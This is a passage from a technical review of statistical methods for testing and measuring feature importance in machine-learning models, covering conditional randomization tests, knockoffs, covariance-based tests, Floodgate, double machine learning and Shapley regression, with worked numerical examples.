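| Gaussian knockoffs | 120 | 21 | – |

AICO did well and was more than a thousand times faster than the next-fastest test. But a test with an error rate of exactly 5% would, on average, flag 3.5 of the 70 useless features by chance, so flagging four or five doesn't indicate a fault. AICO probably flags fewer because masking a useless feature removes a little noise from the predictions, which makes the median change slightly negative and the test reject less often than its stated rate. The knockoff methods limit the share of false findings among all findings, so their counts are not directly comparable. The signals were so strong that all four tests found every real feature, so the benchmark provides little information about power.

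Masking, like shuffling, can create implausible cases. Two of the useless features had a correlation of 0.85, so setting one to its average while the other stays high produces a combination that is rare in the training data. In 2,000 runs at the original size, AICO flagged these two features 117 and 118 times, and each of the other five at most twice. When Giesecke and colleagues replaced the average with a linear prediction from the other features and also averaged the three best of five networks, the counts for the pair fell to 0 and 1.

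The reference value affects the ranking as well. AICO ranked a yes-or-no feature with a slope of 5 as the most important, while refit importance and the two conditional tests ranked it sixth. Masking flips this feature in every case, which moves the prediction by the full 5 and raises the squared error by about 25. The median increase for a continuous feature with the same slope was only 12.9, because many of its values are already close to the average that replaces them. Its average increase would be about 42, so ranking by the average would put it ahead of the yes-or-no feature.

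### What the median leaves out

Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and it has no effect up to 0.8 but raises the outcome by 10 above that. The noise has a variance of 1, and boosted trees have learned the pattern perfectly. Masking replaces the feature with its average, which is 0. This changes nothing for 90% of cases, but it raises the squared error by about 100 for the 10% above 0.8.

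The median change in loss is zero and the loss rises in only 10% of cases, so AICO will not detect the feature however large the test set is, even though it may be the most important feature in the model for those cases. The mean change is 10, with a standard error of about 1 for 1,000 test cases, which gives a t-statistic of about 10.

The result depends on how the test treats ties. Giesecke and colleagues count an exact zero as evidence against the feature, which they describe as the conservative choice. Dropping the zeros would leave about 100 cases, nearly all with a higher loss, and the feature would be highly significant. A neural network would probably give a different result, because its predictions would vary slightly below 0.8. If masking raised the loss in half of the unaffected cases, the loss would rise in 45% + 10% = 55% of all cases. With 1,000 test cases, the p-value would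 be about 0.001, but the median change, which AICO reports as the effect size, would still be close to zero.

Something like this happens in the classification version of the benchmark, where the network's predicted probabilities were already close to 0 or 1 for most cases. One real feature had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ and a median change in loss of about 10⁻¹⁷. The p-value is correct for the hypothesis, but the median doesn't measure how much the feature matters.

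Giesecke and colleagues also applied AICO to credit-card defaults in Taiwan, with 7,500 test cases. Marital status was significant, with a median of 0.002. The amount of the most recent payment had a median of −0.012 and a p-value of 1.000. The model uses the payment amount, since masking it changes the typical loss more than masking marital status does. The payment amount might slightly worsen most predictions and greatly improve a few, which would make the mean positive, but the published results contain only medians. These results don't show that payment amounts are irrelevant to default.

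A few extreme cases can dominate a mean, and a mean change of 10 could come from a change of 100 in one case out of ten or a change of 10 in every case. One remedy is to test subgroups. Education was not significant among all cardholders, but its p-value was about 0.012 among single cardholders, which is weak evidence after a search through many features and more than one subgroup.

Lei and colleagues look for local effects more systematically by calculating an interval for Δ_j at each case and plotting the intervals against the feature's values. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, one feature mattered only when it was negative and another only when it was positive, and the intervals rose above zero in those ranges. The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all cases, so it may not hold at a particular value of the feature.

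### When two features carry the same information

Correlation pushes refit importance towards zero. For a linear model with squared error, Verdinelli and Wasserman show that

refit importance of X_j = slope² × the variance of X_j that the other features cannot predict.

Suppose two features each have a variance of 1, and the outcome depends only on the first, with a slope of 1. The first feature's importance is 1 when the two are uncorrelated, 0.19 when their correlation is 0.9, and 0.02 when it is 0.99, even though the slope stays the same. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) attributes the decline to retraining, since the model retrained without the first feature can recover the missing information from the second.

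Verdinelli and Wasserman propose measuring the importance X_j would have if it kept its own distribution but were independent of the other features. In the example, this importance is 1 at every correlation. However, estimating it requires predictions for combinations of features that rarely occur, a difficulty it shares with shuffling. Because the resulting intervals were wide, they suggest a simpler model in which X_j has a linear effect and the other features can have any effect, possibly with interactions. This model is easier to estimate, but it rules out most of the curvature that a flexible model could have found.

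Two years later, in *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman called the correction for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because it introduces other biases. They recommended dividing ordinary refit importance by the variance of X_j that the other features cannot predict. At a correlation of 0.99, this gives 0.02/0.02 = 1, the squared slope. But dividing by 0.02 multiplies any error in the estimated importance by 50, and with perfect correlation the ratio is 0/0. In nonlinear models, the division often reduces the effect of correlation without removing it.

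Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that whether importance should be free of correlation depends on what a researcher wants it to capture. This seems right. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who is considering another blood test. If the existing tests already supply the same information, the doctor should want the new test's importance to be near zero. It would be a mistake to conclude that the outcome doesn't depend on whatever the new test measures. Verdinelli and Wasserman themselves call the zero "technically correct" and worry mainly that users will misread it.

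Removing correlated features as a group avoids part of the problem without extrapolation. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, removing the first feature alone raises the average squared error by 0.02, while removing both raises it by 1. The group's importance shows that the pair matters, but not which of the two features is responsible.

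## Can machine learning test whether a feature adds anything given the others?

Machine learning can test this, but every method relies on an assumption that the data cannot fully check. The null hypothesis is conditional independence, written

Y ⊥ X_j | X_-j.

A feature X_j adds nothing given the others if, in the population, cases with the same values of all the other features have the same distribution of the outcome Y, whatever their value of X_j.

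### No test works for every distribution

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that testing whether a feature adds anything given the others is impossible without assumptions when the other features are continuous. If a test keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% for every distribution that satisfies the null, its power is at most 5% against every alternative, whatever the sample size. A researcher could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

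The proof works by hiding one feature inside another. Suppose blood pressure depends on both age and salt intake, and a test detects the effect of salt given age in 80% of samples. Now suppose everyone's salt intake is added to the distant digits of their recorded age, so that a person aged 47.31 who eats 8.3 grams a day is recorded as 47.3100000083. The ages have changed by less than a millionth of a year, so the test should still reject in about 80% of samples. But the recorded age now reveals the salt intake, so salt adds nothing given age and the null is true. These rejections are therefore false positives, and the test can bring their rate down to 5% only by rejecting just as rarely in the original population. Inspecting the distant digits doesn't solve the problem, because Shah and Peters construct many ways of hiding the feature and show that every test misses at least one of them.

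A milder version of this problem is common in real data. If the relationship between age and blood pressure has a sharp bend that the model smooths over, and salt intake is correlated with age, salt intake can help predict what the model missed. It then looks useful even though it would add nothing to a model that captured the effect of age correctly.

The theorem does not apply when the other features take only a few values. If sex is the only other feature, a researcher can run a permutation test among men and another among women, then combine the two. If the other features are continuous, there may be no two cases with the same values, so the researcher has to rule out some of the distributions that satisfy the null by assumption. Some methods assume that the researcher knows how X_j varies given the other features. Others assume that flexible models can learn two regressions well enough.

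### Simulating the feature

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, assume that the distribution of the features is known and make no assumption about how the outcome depends on them. Their conditional randomization test has four steps:

1. Compute any importance score for X_j on the real data.
2. For each case, draw a new value of X_j from its distribution given that case's other features, without using the outcome.
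3. Compute the score again in the same way, including any refitting.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and calculate the p-value as in an ordinary permutation test, with the "+1" correction.

If the null is true, the outcome carries no information about X_j beyond what is in the other features, so the real column is one more draw from the distribution in step 2. The p-value is exact for any sample size and any model, and a bad model only lowers the test's power.

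Researchers sometimes know the distribution of a feature. In a randomized experiment they set it, and in a genetic cross it follows from the laws of inheritance. They can also estimate it accurately if they have a large dataset with the same features, even without the outcome. In most observational studies they have to estimate it from limited data, so the guarantee is only approximate.

Refitting the model for every draw takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 features and 999 draws for each, it means fitting about a million models. *The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by training one model and using its loss on held-back data as the score, so each draw requires only new predictions.

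They tried the test on 100 simulated datasets, each with 500 cases and 500 features, of which 40 affected the outcome. Every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5. They aimed to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings, to 10%. When they shuffled each feature instead of simulating it from the others, the rate was nearly 80%. Simulating from an estimated distribution made the rate much lower, but it was still above 10%. They got close to 10% only after fitting 100 versions of the estimated distribution to resampled data and weighting the draws so that the p-values would err upward.

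The test generally found more of the real features when it used a better predictive model. A random forest of 20 trees was an exception, with low power in every run. A simulated value is often close to the real one, so it tends to fall on the same side of every split in the trees. The loss then stays the same, and the test counts ties against the feature. These comparisons used five-fold cross-validation to avoid wasting data, but Tansey and colleagues had not proved that this version of the test is valid.

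An error in a feature's estimated distribution does less harm if the model barely uses the feature. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) shows that, for tests based on a model's loss, the damage depends on the product of this error and how much the fitted model still relies on a feature that adds nothing. If the model ignored the feature, even very inaccurate replacement values would not change its predictions. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) proves a similar property for a test that needs only the expected values of continuous features, not their whole distributions, and that does not hold back any data.

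### A pretrained model as the simulator

Estimating a separate distribution for each feature is a lot of work. Salem (2026), in *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, estimates these distributions with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables. It can predict the full distribution of one column in a new table from the others without further training.

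Salem uses TabPFN both to predict the outcome and to simulate the feature. The score is the average log probability that the model gives to the actual outcomes in a held-back 20% of the data, and the test compares it with 1,000 simulated scores. Salem ran the test five times on each of 11 simulated settings.

The false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 10%. Overall, there were about 8 false rejections in 280 tests, or 3%, which is reassuring. The 10% rate came from a setting with two strongly correlated features, but was only 2 rejections in 20 tests. If the true rate were 5% and the tests were independent, two or more rejections would occur about a quarter of the time. Five runs per setting are too few to show whether correlation is a problem.

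The test found every relevant feature in eight settings, and 60% and 40% of them in two settings with curves and interactions. In the last setting, the outcome was the sine of one feature plus noise, and a second feature was almost a copy of the first. The test never detected the first feature, probably because the near-copy left it very little to add. Yet it always detected the relevant feature in a linear setting with the same kind of near-copy. Salem gives the correlation there as about 0.7, but the published formula implies 0.995, so it is unclear how difficult that setting was.

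Salem describes the p-values as valid in finite samples. This holds only if TabPFN's distribution for the feature is correct, which its pretraining does not guarantee for a new dataset.

### Knockoffs

Candès and colleagues also proposed a method that needs less computation, for datasets with many features. The researcher creates an artificial copy, called a knockoff, of every feature at once, without using the outcome. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The knockoff of weight must therefore be related to height, and to the knockoff of height, just as real weight is.

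The researcher then trains one model on the real features and the knockoffs together and calculates

W_j = importance of X_j − importance of its knockoff.

If X_j adds nothing, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores is therefore a rough estimate of how many useless features have large positive ones. Suppose 40 features have a W_j of at least 0.3 and three have a W_j of −0.3 or lower. The estimated share of false findings among the 40 is (1 + 3)/40 = 10%. The method picks the lowest cutoff at which this estimate is no higher than the target, and selects every feature at or above it. If the knockoffs are correct, this controls the false discovery rate for any sample size and any relationship between the features and the outcome.

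Because of the "+1", a target of 10% requires at least ten selected features, since (1 + 0)/9 is above 10%. At that target, the method therefore cannot select any features from a dataset of eight. It suits genetics much better, and on data about Crohn's disease it made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. However, it gives no p-value or interval for an individual feature, and a 10% false discovery rate does not mean that each selected feature has a 10% chance of being false.

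Knockoffs can have less power than separate tests. In the simulation by Tansey and colleagues, their test found 45% of the real features when it used a lasso, while lasso knockoffs found 15%. *SelectPFN* (2026) tries to improve the importance scores by computing them with a pretrained network for tables, which affects power but not validity. *DiffKnock* (2025) generates the knockoffs themselves with diffusion models, which many image generators use.

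The selected features also depend on one random set of knockoffs, so another set could give a different list. *Network knockoffs* (2026) describes a remedy by Ren and Barber, who generate many sets and average the e-values from them. An e-value is a measure of evidence that remains valid when averaged, and their method still controls the false discovery rate.

### Testing one feature with its knockoff

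*Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Watson and Wright, 2019) uses knockoffs to obtain a p-value for each feature. A model is trained on the real features only. For each test case, X_j is then replaced with its knockoff value and the change in loss is recorded. The average of these changes is the conditional predictive impact. Dividing this average by its standard error gives the statistic for a one-sided t-test, and subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the average gives a lower 95% confidence limit in large samples.

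A useless feature causes less trouble with knockoffs than with refit importance, because its real and knockoff values are interchangeable even if the model gives it some weight.

The t-test directly checks whether this model predicts better with the real values than with the knockoffs. If the knockoffs are correct, a rejection implies conditional dependence, but a failure to reject may only mean that the model missed the relationship. In data on Boston house values, the share of old houses had almost no impact in a linear regression but a significant one in a support vector machine, a more flexible model. Watson and Wright suggest that an interaction with the number of rooms explains the difference.

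The choice of loss also matters here. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) points out that these tests detect only the part of the dependence that the loss captures.

Watson and Wright simulated 10,000 datasets of 1,000 cases with ten correlated features. One feature had no effect, and the others had effects of increasing size. The test kept to its 5% error rate with linear regression, forests, neural networks and support vector machines. The conditions were favorable because the features were normally distributed, as the method that generated the knockoffs assumed.

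The evidence from a breast cancer dataset, with 94 tumor samples and 13,064 genes, is less convincing. The test linked 660 of 2,609 gene sets to an aggressive subtype, while two standard methods, which test marginal associations, found 137 and 74. Watson and Wright consider this notable because a conditional test should usually find fewer associations. It could also be a warning sign, since 94 samples are very few for estimating how 13,064 genes vary together, and poor knockoffs produce false positives. Many of the top gene sets came from cancer studies, which suggests that the test found real signal but does not show how many of the 660 are false.

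### Multiplying two residuals

Shah and Peters propose a test that needs no simulated features. The researcher trains one model to predict X_j from the other features and another to predict the outcome from the same features. For each case, the researcher multiplies the two residuals, the parts that the models failed to predict:

r_i = (x_ij − predicted x_ij) × (y_i − predicted y_i).

The test statistic, called the generalised covariance measure, is

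T = √n × (average of r_i) / (standard deviation of r_i).

If people who eat more salt than expected for their age also tend to have higher blood pressure than expected, most of the products are positive and T is large. Under the null, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With linear regressions, the test is close to the usual test of a partial correlation.

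The test tolerates some error in the two models because its bias depends on the product of their errors. If both residuals have a variance of 1 and each model's predictions are typically off by 0.1, the bias in the average product is at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.03, so the bias hardly matters. With 100,000 cases, the standard error is 0.003, and the same bias could easily produce a false positive. The models must therefore improve as the number of cases, n, grows. The bias becomes negligible if both typical errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), and one can shrink more slowly if the other shrinks fast enough to compensate. The test also needs only two averages, not the whole distribution required to simulate a feature.

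Its weakness is that positive and negative products can cancel. Suppose a drug raises blood pressure in women and lowers it by the same amount in men. The products tend to be positive for women and negative for men, so their average is close to zero. A U-shaped effect can cancel in the same way. More data doesn't help, because the quantity the test estimates is itself zero. Watson and Wright saw this in a nonlinear version of their simulation, where each feature had one effect in the middle half of its distribution and the opposite effect at both ends. The generalised covariance measure had almost no power there, although it did best when the relationships were linear.

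### Learning a direction before testing it

In *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022) prevent the cancellation by first learning what kind of effect to look for. They split the data in half. On one half, they train a model with all the features and estimate how much X_j adds to its prediction beyond what the other features would predict. In the drug example, this estimate is positive for treated women and negative for treated men.

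On the other half, they calculate residuals as before but use the learned direction in place of X_j:

L_i = (y_i − predicted y_i) × (direction_i − predicted direction_i),

with both predictions based on X_-j only. Treated women have higher blood pressure than expected and a positive direction, while treated men have lower blood pressure than expected and a negative direction. Both groups now tend to have positive products. The average divided by its standard error is the projected covariance measure, and the test rejects when it is above 1.645. The full version also gives less weight to cases in which the outcome is very noisy.

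If X_j adds nothing given the other features, the direction learned from the first half is only noise. It isn't systematically related to the residuals in the second half, so the products average about zero. The direction may be tiny, but multiplying it by any positive number leaves the test statistic unchanged, which helps the test avoid the problem of vanishing standard errors that affects differences in loss.

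The projected covariance measure can have much more power than comparing losses on separate halves. In the earlier example with 10,000 cases and a noise variance of 1, the loss comparison missed a true importance of 0.047 about half the time. If the learned direction were right, the projected covariance measure would miss an importance of about 0.0005 equally often. In practice the direction contains errors, particularly when the effect is weak.

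The null hypothesis here is that X_j doesn't change the outcome's average once the other features are known, so the test isn't designed to detect a feature that changes only the spread. With a yes-or-no outcome, this null is the same as conditional independence. The impossibility theorem applies to this null too, and the test again depends on how well the regressions are learned.

Because the result depends on how the data are split, Lundborg and colleagues recommend averaging the statistic over many splits. They still compare the average with 1.645, although a worst-case guarantee would require a cutoff of about 2.06. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) develops versions of both covariance measures whose p-values come from permutations instead of the bell curve.

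### What follows from a rejection

If the assumptions hold, a rejection shows that the outcome depends on X_j for at least some values of the other features. In a treatment study, under the usual causal assumptions, rejecting the null of Lundborg and colleagues means that the treatment has an average effect in at least one subgroup. The rejection does not identify the subgroup or show whether the treatment helps or harms it.

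The projected covariance measure is positive for a real effect whether the outcome goes up, down or both. The generalised covariance measure can be positive or negative, but its sign is that of an average that may combine opposite effects. None of these tests shows whether the relationship is a line, a step or a U, or where along the feature's range it occurs, and the p-value does not measure the size of the effect.

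### A lower bound on the size

*Floodgate* (Zhang and Janson, 2020) also measures how much a feature adds. Its measure, I, is the square root of the population importance for squared error, so it has the same units as the outcome. For example, if a coin flip decides who gets a treatment that raises blood pressure by 10 points in everyone who takes it, I is 5.

The ideal prediction function is unknown, so Zhang and Janson replace it with any working model trained on separate data. They calculate two quantities for each remaining case:

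- R_i = y_i × (the model's prediction − its average prediction over the plausible values of X_j)
- V_i = the variance of the model's prediction over those values

The plausible values come from the distribution of X_j given the case's other features, which the method assumes is known. The lower 95% confidence limit for I is

(average of R_i) / √(average of V_i) − 1.645 standard errors,

or zero if this is negative.

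The ratio estimates a quantity that can never exceed I, however bad the working model is. Suppose X_j has variance 1, is independent of the other features and has a true slope of 2, so that I is 2. If the model learned a slope of 1, the average of R_i is about 2 and the average of V_i is 1, so the ratio is still about 2. The method therefore corrects for a model with the right shape but the wrong scale. If the true effect is a symmetric U and the model is a straight line, the ratio is about zero, which is still a correct lower bound on I but too low to be useful.

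A working model that is not ideal also provides some protection when the assumed distribution of X_j is slightly wrong, because the ratio is already below I. There is no such protection when the feature is useless, because I is then zero and any upward error can produce a false positive.

Floodgate measures the size of an effect but not its direction. If the treatment raised blood pressure by 10 points in half the patients and lowered it by 10 in the other half, the value of I would still be 5.

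Zhang and Janson also prove that no comparably useful upper bound exists for continuous features without further assumptions. An upper bound that is valid for every relationship must usually exceed the true importance by at least the variance of the noise, because with a finite sample nobody can rule out that the apparent noise is an extremely jagged function of X_j. A researcher can therefore show that a feature has at least a certain importance, but can show that it is unimportant only by assuming something about the relationship, such as that it is smooth.

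## Can a flexible model be given something like a regression table?

Several methods give each feature a coefficient, a standard error and a p-value without requiring the whole model to be linear. The coefficient is an ordinary slope only if the relationship is a straight line. For a curve, it may be a weighted average of many slopes, a measure of how well the model learned the feature's contribution, or the slope of a line through the model's predictions.

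### A slope from two sets of residuals

Chernozhukov and colleagues, in *Double/debiased machine learning for treatment and structural parameters* (2018), start from the partially linear model,

Y = θ·X_j + g(X_-j) + noise.

Here g can be any function of the other features, including one with curves and interactions, but the slope θ on X_j is the same for everyone. Flexible machine-learning models avoid overfitting by shrinking or smoothing their estimates, so using them to fit θ and g together gives a biased estimate of θ.

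Double machine learning instead uses the two regressions behind the generalised covariance measure, which predict X_j and the outcome from the other features, and adds cross-fitting. The slope is then

θ̂ = Σ (residual of X_j × residual of Y) / Σ (residual of X_j)².

Shah and Peters test whether the average product of the residuals is zero. Dividing it by the average squared residual of X_j turns it into a slope. Suppose that for 1,000 people the salt residuals have an average square of 4, and their average product with the blood-pressure residuals is 3.2. The slope is 3.2/4 = 0.8 points of blood pressure per gram of salt. If the remaining variation in blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is about 10/(√1,000 × 2) = 0.16. The result looks just like the row for television advertising:

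| | Coefficient | Standard error | t-statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 0.80 | 0.16 | 5.1 | < 0.0001 |

Small errors in the two models have little effect on the estimated slope, a property called Neyman orthogonality. But an interval for the slope needs a more accurate model of X_j than the covariance test does. When the true slope is zero, a good model of the outcome can make up for a poor model of X_j, as in that test. When the true slope is not zero, errors in predicting X_j also inflate the denominator of the estimate.

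Suppose the true slope is 2, the unpredictable part of X_j has a variance of 1, and the predictions of X_j are typically off by 0.2. The estimate is then about 2/(1 + 0.04) = 1.92, even with a perfect model of the outcome. With 10,000 cases and a noise variance of 1, the standard error is about 0.01, so the 95% interval would miss the true slope. The typical error in predicting X_j must therefore shrink faster than n^(−1/4), however good the model of the outcome is.

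### What the slope means when effects vary

If the effect of X_j is not the same for everyone, θ̂ still estimates a definite population quantity:

θ = average of Cov(X_j, Y | X_-j) / average of Var(X_j | X_-j).

The covariance measures how X_j and the outcome vary together among cases with the same other features. Groups in which X_j varies more get more weight in the slope. Suppose a treatment raises test scores by 10 points in young people and by 2 in old people, and the two groups are equally large. Half of the young people and 10% of the old people receive it. The variance of a yes-or-no treatment is the share treated times the share untreated, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.09. The slope is (0.25 × 10 + 0.09 × 2)/0.34 = 7.9, although the average effect is 6.

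When the relationship is curved, double machine learning reports a weighted average of the local slopes, with the most weight on the middle of the feature's range. If the feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is independent of the others, the weight at x is 6x(1 − x), which is zero at both ends. If the outcome is flat up to 0.8 and then climbs with a slope of 10, the reported slope is about 1.04. Every case has a local slope of either 0 or 10, and their plain average is 2. For a symmetric U, the falling and rising halves cancel and the reported slope is zero.

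Some statisticians choose such slopes deliberately. *Models as Approximations* (Buja and colleagues, 2019) treats a regression slope as a projection, the slope of the straight line that best approximates the true relationship. This slope exists even if the relationship is curved, but its standard error must allow for the scatter that curvature adds. *Assumption-Lean Inference for Generalised Linear Model Parameters* (Vansteelandt and Dukes, 2022) proposes targets such as the ratio above, which equals the usual coefficient if the linear model is correct and remains well defined otherwise. The argument for such targets is strongest when researchers need to choose one number to estimate before seeing the data, because choosing a model after looking at the data makes the usual standard errors too small.

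The drawback is that a projection depends on who is in the study. If the outcome is X_j² and the feature is spread symmetrically around its average, the slope is twice that average. Two studies with averages of 1 and −1 would therefore report slopes of 2 and −2. Both slopes would be correct, but they wouldn't show that the studies had found the same curve.

Reporting several numbers preserves some of the variation. In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2018), Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues train a model on half of the participants to predict how much each person benefits from a treatment. They then use the other half to estimate two kinds of summary:

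- The best linear predictor consists of the average effect and a second coefficient, which measures how much the true effect rises when the predicted effect rises by one unit. The second coefficient is 1 if the predictions are right and 0 if effects don't vary or the model has missed the variation.
- Group averages are the average effects among, for example, the fifth of participants with the lowest predicted benefit, the next fifth, and so on.

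These summaries are valid even if the model is poor, but they are less informative. If a drug raised blood pressure in women and lowered it by the same amount in men, the single slope would be about zero. A good model would separate women from men, and the group averages would have opposite signs.

### Regressing the outcome on Shapley values

A Shapley value is a feature's share of one prediction. Suppose a model's average prediction of blood pressure is 120. For one patient, the prediction is 130 with only the patient's age, 124 with only the salt intake, and 138 with both. Age contributes 10 if it is added first and 14 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 12. Salt contributes 4 or 8, so its value is 6. The two values sum to 18, the difference between 138 and 120. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software fills it in with values from other cases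 and averages the predictions.

Joseph (2019), in *From interpretability to inference*, uses these values to build a test. The researcher trains a model, computes Shapley values for cases outside the training data, and fits a linear regression of the outcomes on those values:

y_i = β_0·φ_0 + β_1·φ_i1 + … + β_p·φ_ip + error.

Here φ_0 is the average prediction and φ_i1 is the first feature's Shapley value for case i. Joseph argues that the true value of each coefficient is either 1, if the feature contributes to the outcome, or 0, if it is noise. The value is 1 for a contributing feature because a correctly learned contribution of 5 points goes with an outcome 5 points higher. The null hypothesis is that the coefficient is zero or negative, because the Shapley values already include the sign of the effect. If exercise lowers blood pressure, people who exercise a lot have negative Shapley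 values and below-average blood pressure, so the coefficient is still positive.

A coefficient near 1 means that the learned contribution matches the data. It doesn't indicate the shape of the contribution, because a rising line, a falling line, a step and a U all have a coefficient of 1 if the model has learned them correctly. Only a plot of the Shapley values against the feature would show the shape.

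The coefficient does not measure the size of the effect either. Joseph shows that for an ordinary linear regression, every coefficient becomes 1 and each standard error is divided by the old slope. In the row for television, the slope of 0.0475 would become 1, and the standard error of 0.0027 would become 0.057. The t-statistic would stay the same, but the table would no longer show that $1,000 of advertising goes with 47.5 more units sold. A coefficient below 1 suggests the model has overstated the feature's contribution, and one above 1 suggests it has understated it.

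Joseph simulated a coin-flip treatment t and two independent features, z1 and z2. The outcome was t + t·z1 + z1·z2 plus a little noise. Joseph then split the predictions of a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network into components, using an extension of Shapley values that gives interactions their own shares. In all three models, the coefficients of the three real components approached 1. The 99% intervals for the spurious components overlapped zero. Depending on the model, a few hundred to a thousand cases were enough to tell real components from spurious ones.

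The simulation also confirms that the coefficient doesn't reveal the shape. With 1,000 cases, the component for t·z1 was highly significant in every model, and its coefficient was close to 1. The support vector machine had learned the true straight line almost perfectly, but the forest fit it less accurately, as forests often do with smooth relationships.

The theory's proofs assume independent features, which leaves out the hardest part of the problem, correlated features. If a model learns one feature's contribution imperfectly, the component for a useless but correlated feature can help correct the error and get a positive coefficient. The theory also requires the model's error to shrink at least as fast as 1/√n, which flexible models rarely achieve. Joseph addresses this by dividing the data into many folds, so that each test fold is small compared with its training data. However, the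 models then train on nearly the same cases and share much of their error, so pooling the folds probably brings the problem back.

### How Shapley regression has changed

Joseph's *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, a later version of the original working paper *Shapley regressions* (2019), added a "share coefficient" to restore the missing size and sign. The coefficient's size is the feature's share of all absolute Shapley values, and its sign is that of the feature's slope in an ordinary linear regression. If the feature's effect is a symmetric U, that slope is close to zero, so its sign is mostly due to chance.

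That version analyzed a trial of financial education in about 900 Brazilian schools. With 13,874 students, the rule for choosing the number of folds required 393 folds for the random forest. The support vector machine's results included a coefficient of about 3.2 million for one three-way interaction. That interaction's component was so small that its share of the predictions rounded to 0.000, and a regression on a component that hardly varies can give almost any coefficient. The same can happen with any useless feature as the model learns not to use it.

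The December 2024 version, now titled *From interpretability to inference*, uses the Shapley values themselves as estimates and gets their confidence intervals by retraining the model on resampled data. The regression is now mainly a check on how well the model has learned each component.

The data example is now a Bank of England trial in which more than 1,000 participants read either a technical text about a monetary policy decision or a summary with graphics and everyday examples. On a comprehension test scored from 0 to 7, those who read the text averaged 2.53 and those who read the summary averaged 3.80. Joseph estimated the average gain with several models. He then regressed the summary readers' scores on the gain each model predicted for them, and separately on the part of that gain linked to age. The table gives some of the results, with 95% intervals. The X-learner models the two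 groups separately and combines the results.

| Model | Average gain | Coefficient for predicted gain | Coefficient for the part linked to age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.28 | 0.33 (−0.33 to 0.94) | 0.92 (−0.55 to 2.25) |
| Neural network | 1.21 | 0.30 (−0.76 to 1.50) | 3.00 (−2.52 to 8.81) |
| Support vector machine | 1.25 | 0.99 (−0.16 to 2.09) | 5.01 (3.57 to 6.68) |
| Support vector machine with X-learner | 1.40 | 1.52 (0.93 to 2.11) | 2.79 (2.07 to 3.72) |

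All four models estimated the average gain about equally well, but the forest and the network did not reliably predict who gained most. In both support vector machines, the benefit rose with age and leveled off between 60 and 70. Their age coefficients were 5.0 and 2.8, which suggests the machines understated the differences between ages by roughly those factors. Joseph concludes that the shape of the curves may be trustworthy but the individual values are not. But the regression is weak evidence that the benefit levels off, because a component that rose in a straight line could also have had a significant coefficient.

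*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses a similar regression of test outcomes on Shapley values but treats the trained model as fixed, so its conclusions apply to that model and not to the population.

### A line through the model's predictions

In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) revise their earlier φ-test. The revised method selects the features with the largest average absolute SHAP values, then fits a linear regression of the model's predictions, not the real outcomes, on those features. All variables are measured in standard deviations, so a coefficient of 0.3 means that predictions rise by 0.3 standard deviations when the feature rises by one standard deviation and the other selected features stay constant.

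The p-values in this table test whether the trained model's predictions depend on the features. A model trained on pure noise can have highly significant coefficients, because its predictions depend on the features even though the outcomes don't. Adding cases without outcomes also makes the p-values smaller, since the method needs only predictions.

Kim and colleagues prove that a feature can have the highest SHAP importance and a coefficient of zero. For example, if the fitted function is x1² + 0.5·x2 and the features are independent and standard normal, the average absolute SHAP value is about 0.97 for x1 and 0.40 for x2. But x1 has a coefficient of zero because its effect is a symmetric U.

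To warn of such cases, the table includes the regression's fidelity, the share of the variation in the predictions that the regression reproduces. Here the fidelity is only 11%. But a high fidelity doesn't guarantee that every coefficient is a good summary. For the function 0.1·x1² + x2, the fidelity is 98%, yet the coefficient of x1 is zero.

In tests with random forests on seven real datasets, fidelity ranged from 40% for bicycle rentals to 98% for power plant output. None of the features selected for the power plant had intervals that included zero, but 36% of those selected for bicycle rentals did, even though SHAP ranked them among the most important.

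Kim and colleagues also checked the intervals on artificial outcomes built from the same datasets. The 95% intervals contained the coefficient they got from the full dataset at least 97% of the time in six datasets, but only 75% of the time for California house prices. That dataset also had the most variable fidelity.

### Testing features that the data selected

Selecting the top features and testing them on the same data makes p-values too small. Suppose a researcher tests only features with a z-statistic above 2, and one has a z-statistic of 2.1. Its ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.018. But among useless features that pass the cutoff, 79% have a z-statistic above 2.1, so the correct p-value is 0.79.

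Kim and colleagues do not correct for this and describe their intervals as nominal. According to *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026), the original method used selective inference but treated the features chosen by SHAP as if fixed in advance.

Shida and colleagues correct for the selection exactly, in a restricted setting. For each feature, they fit regressions with and without it for every subset of the other features, then average the reductions in training loss using Shapley weights. After selecting the highest-scoring features, they compare the observed result only with hypothetical outcomes that would have led to the same selection and tuning.

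The p-values are exact for any sample size if the noise is independent and normally distributed with a known variance. The regressions must also use curves fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes, which rules out forests and ordinary neural networks. Computation also limits the method, because each feature requires 512 subsets with ten features and more than 500 million with 30.

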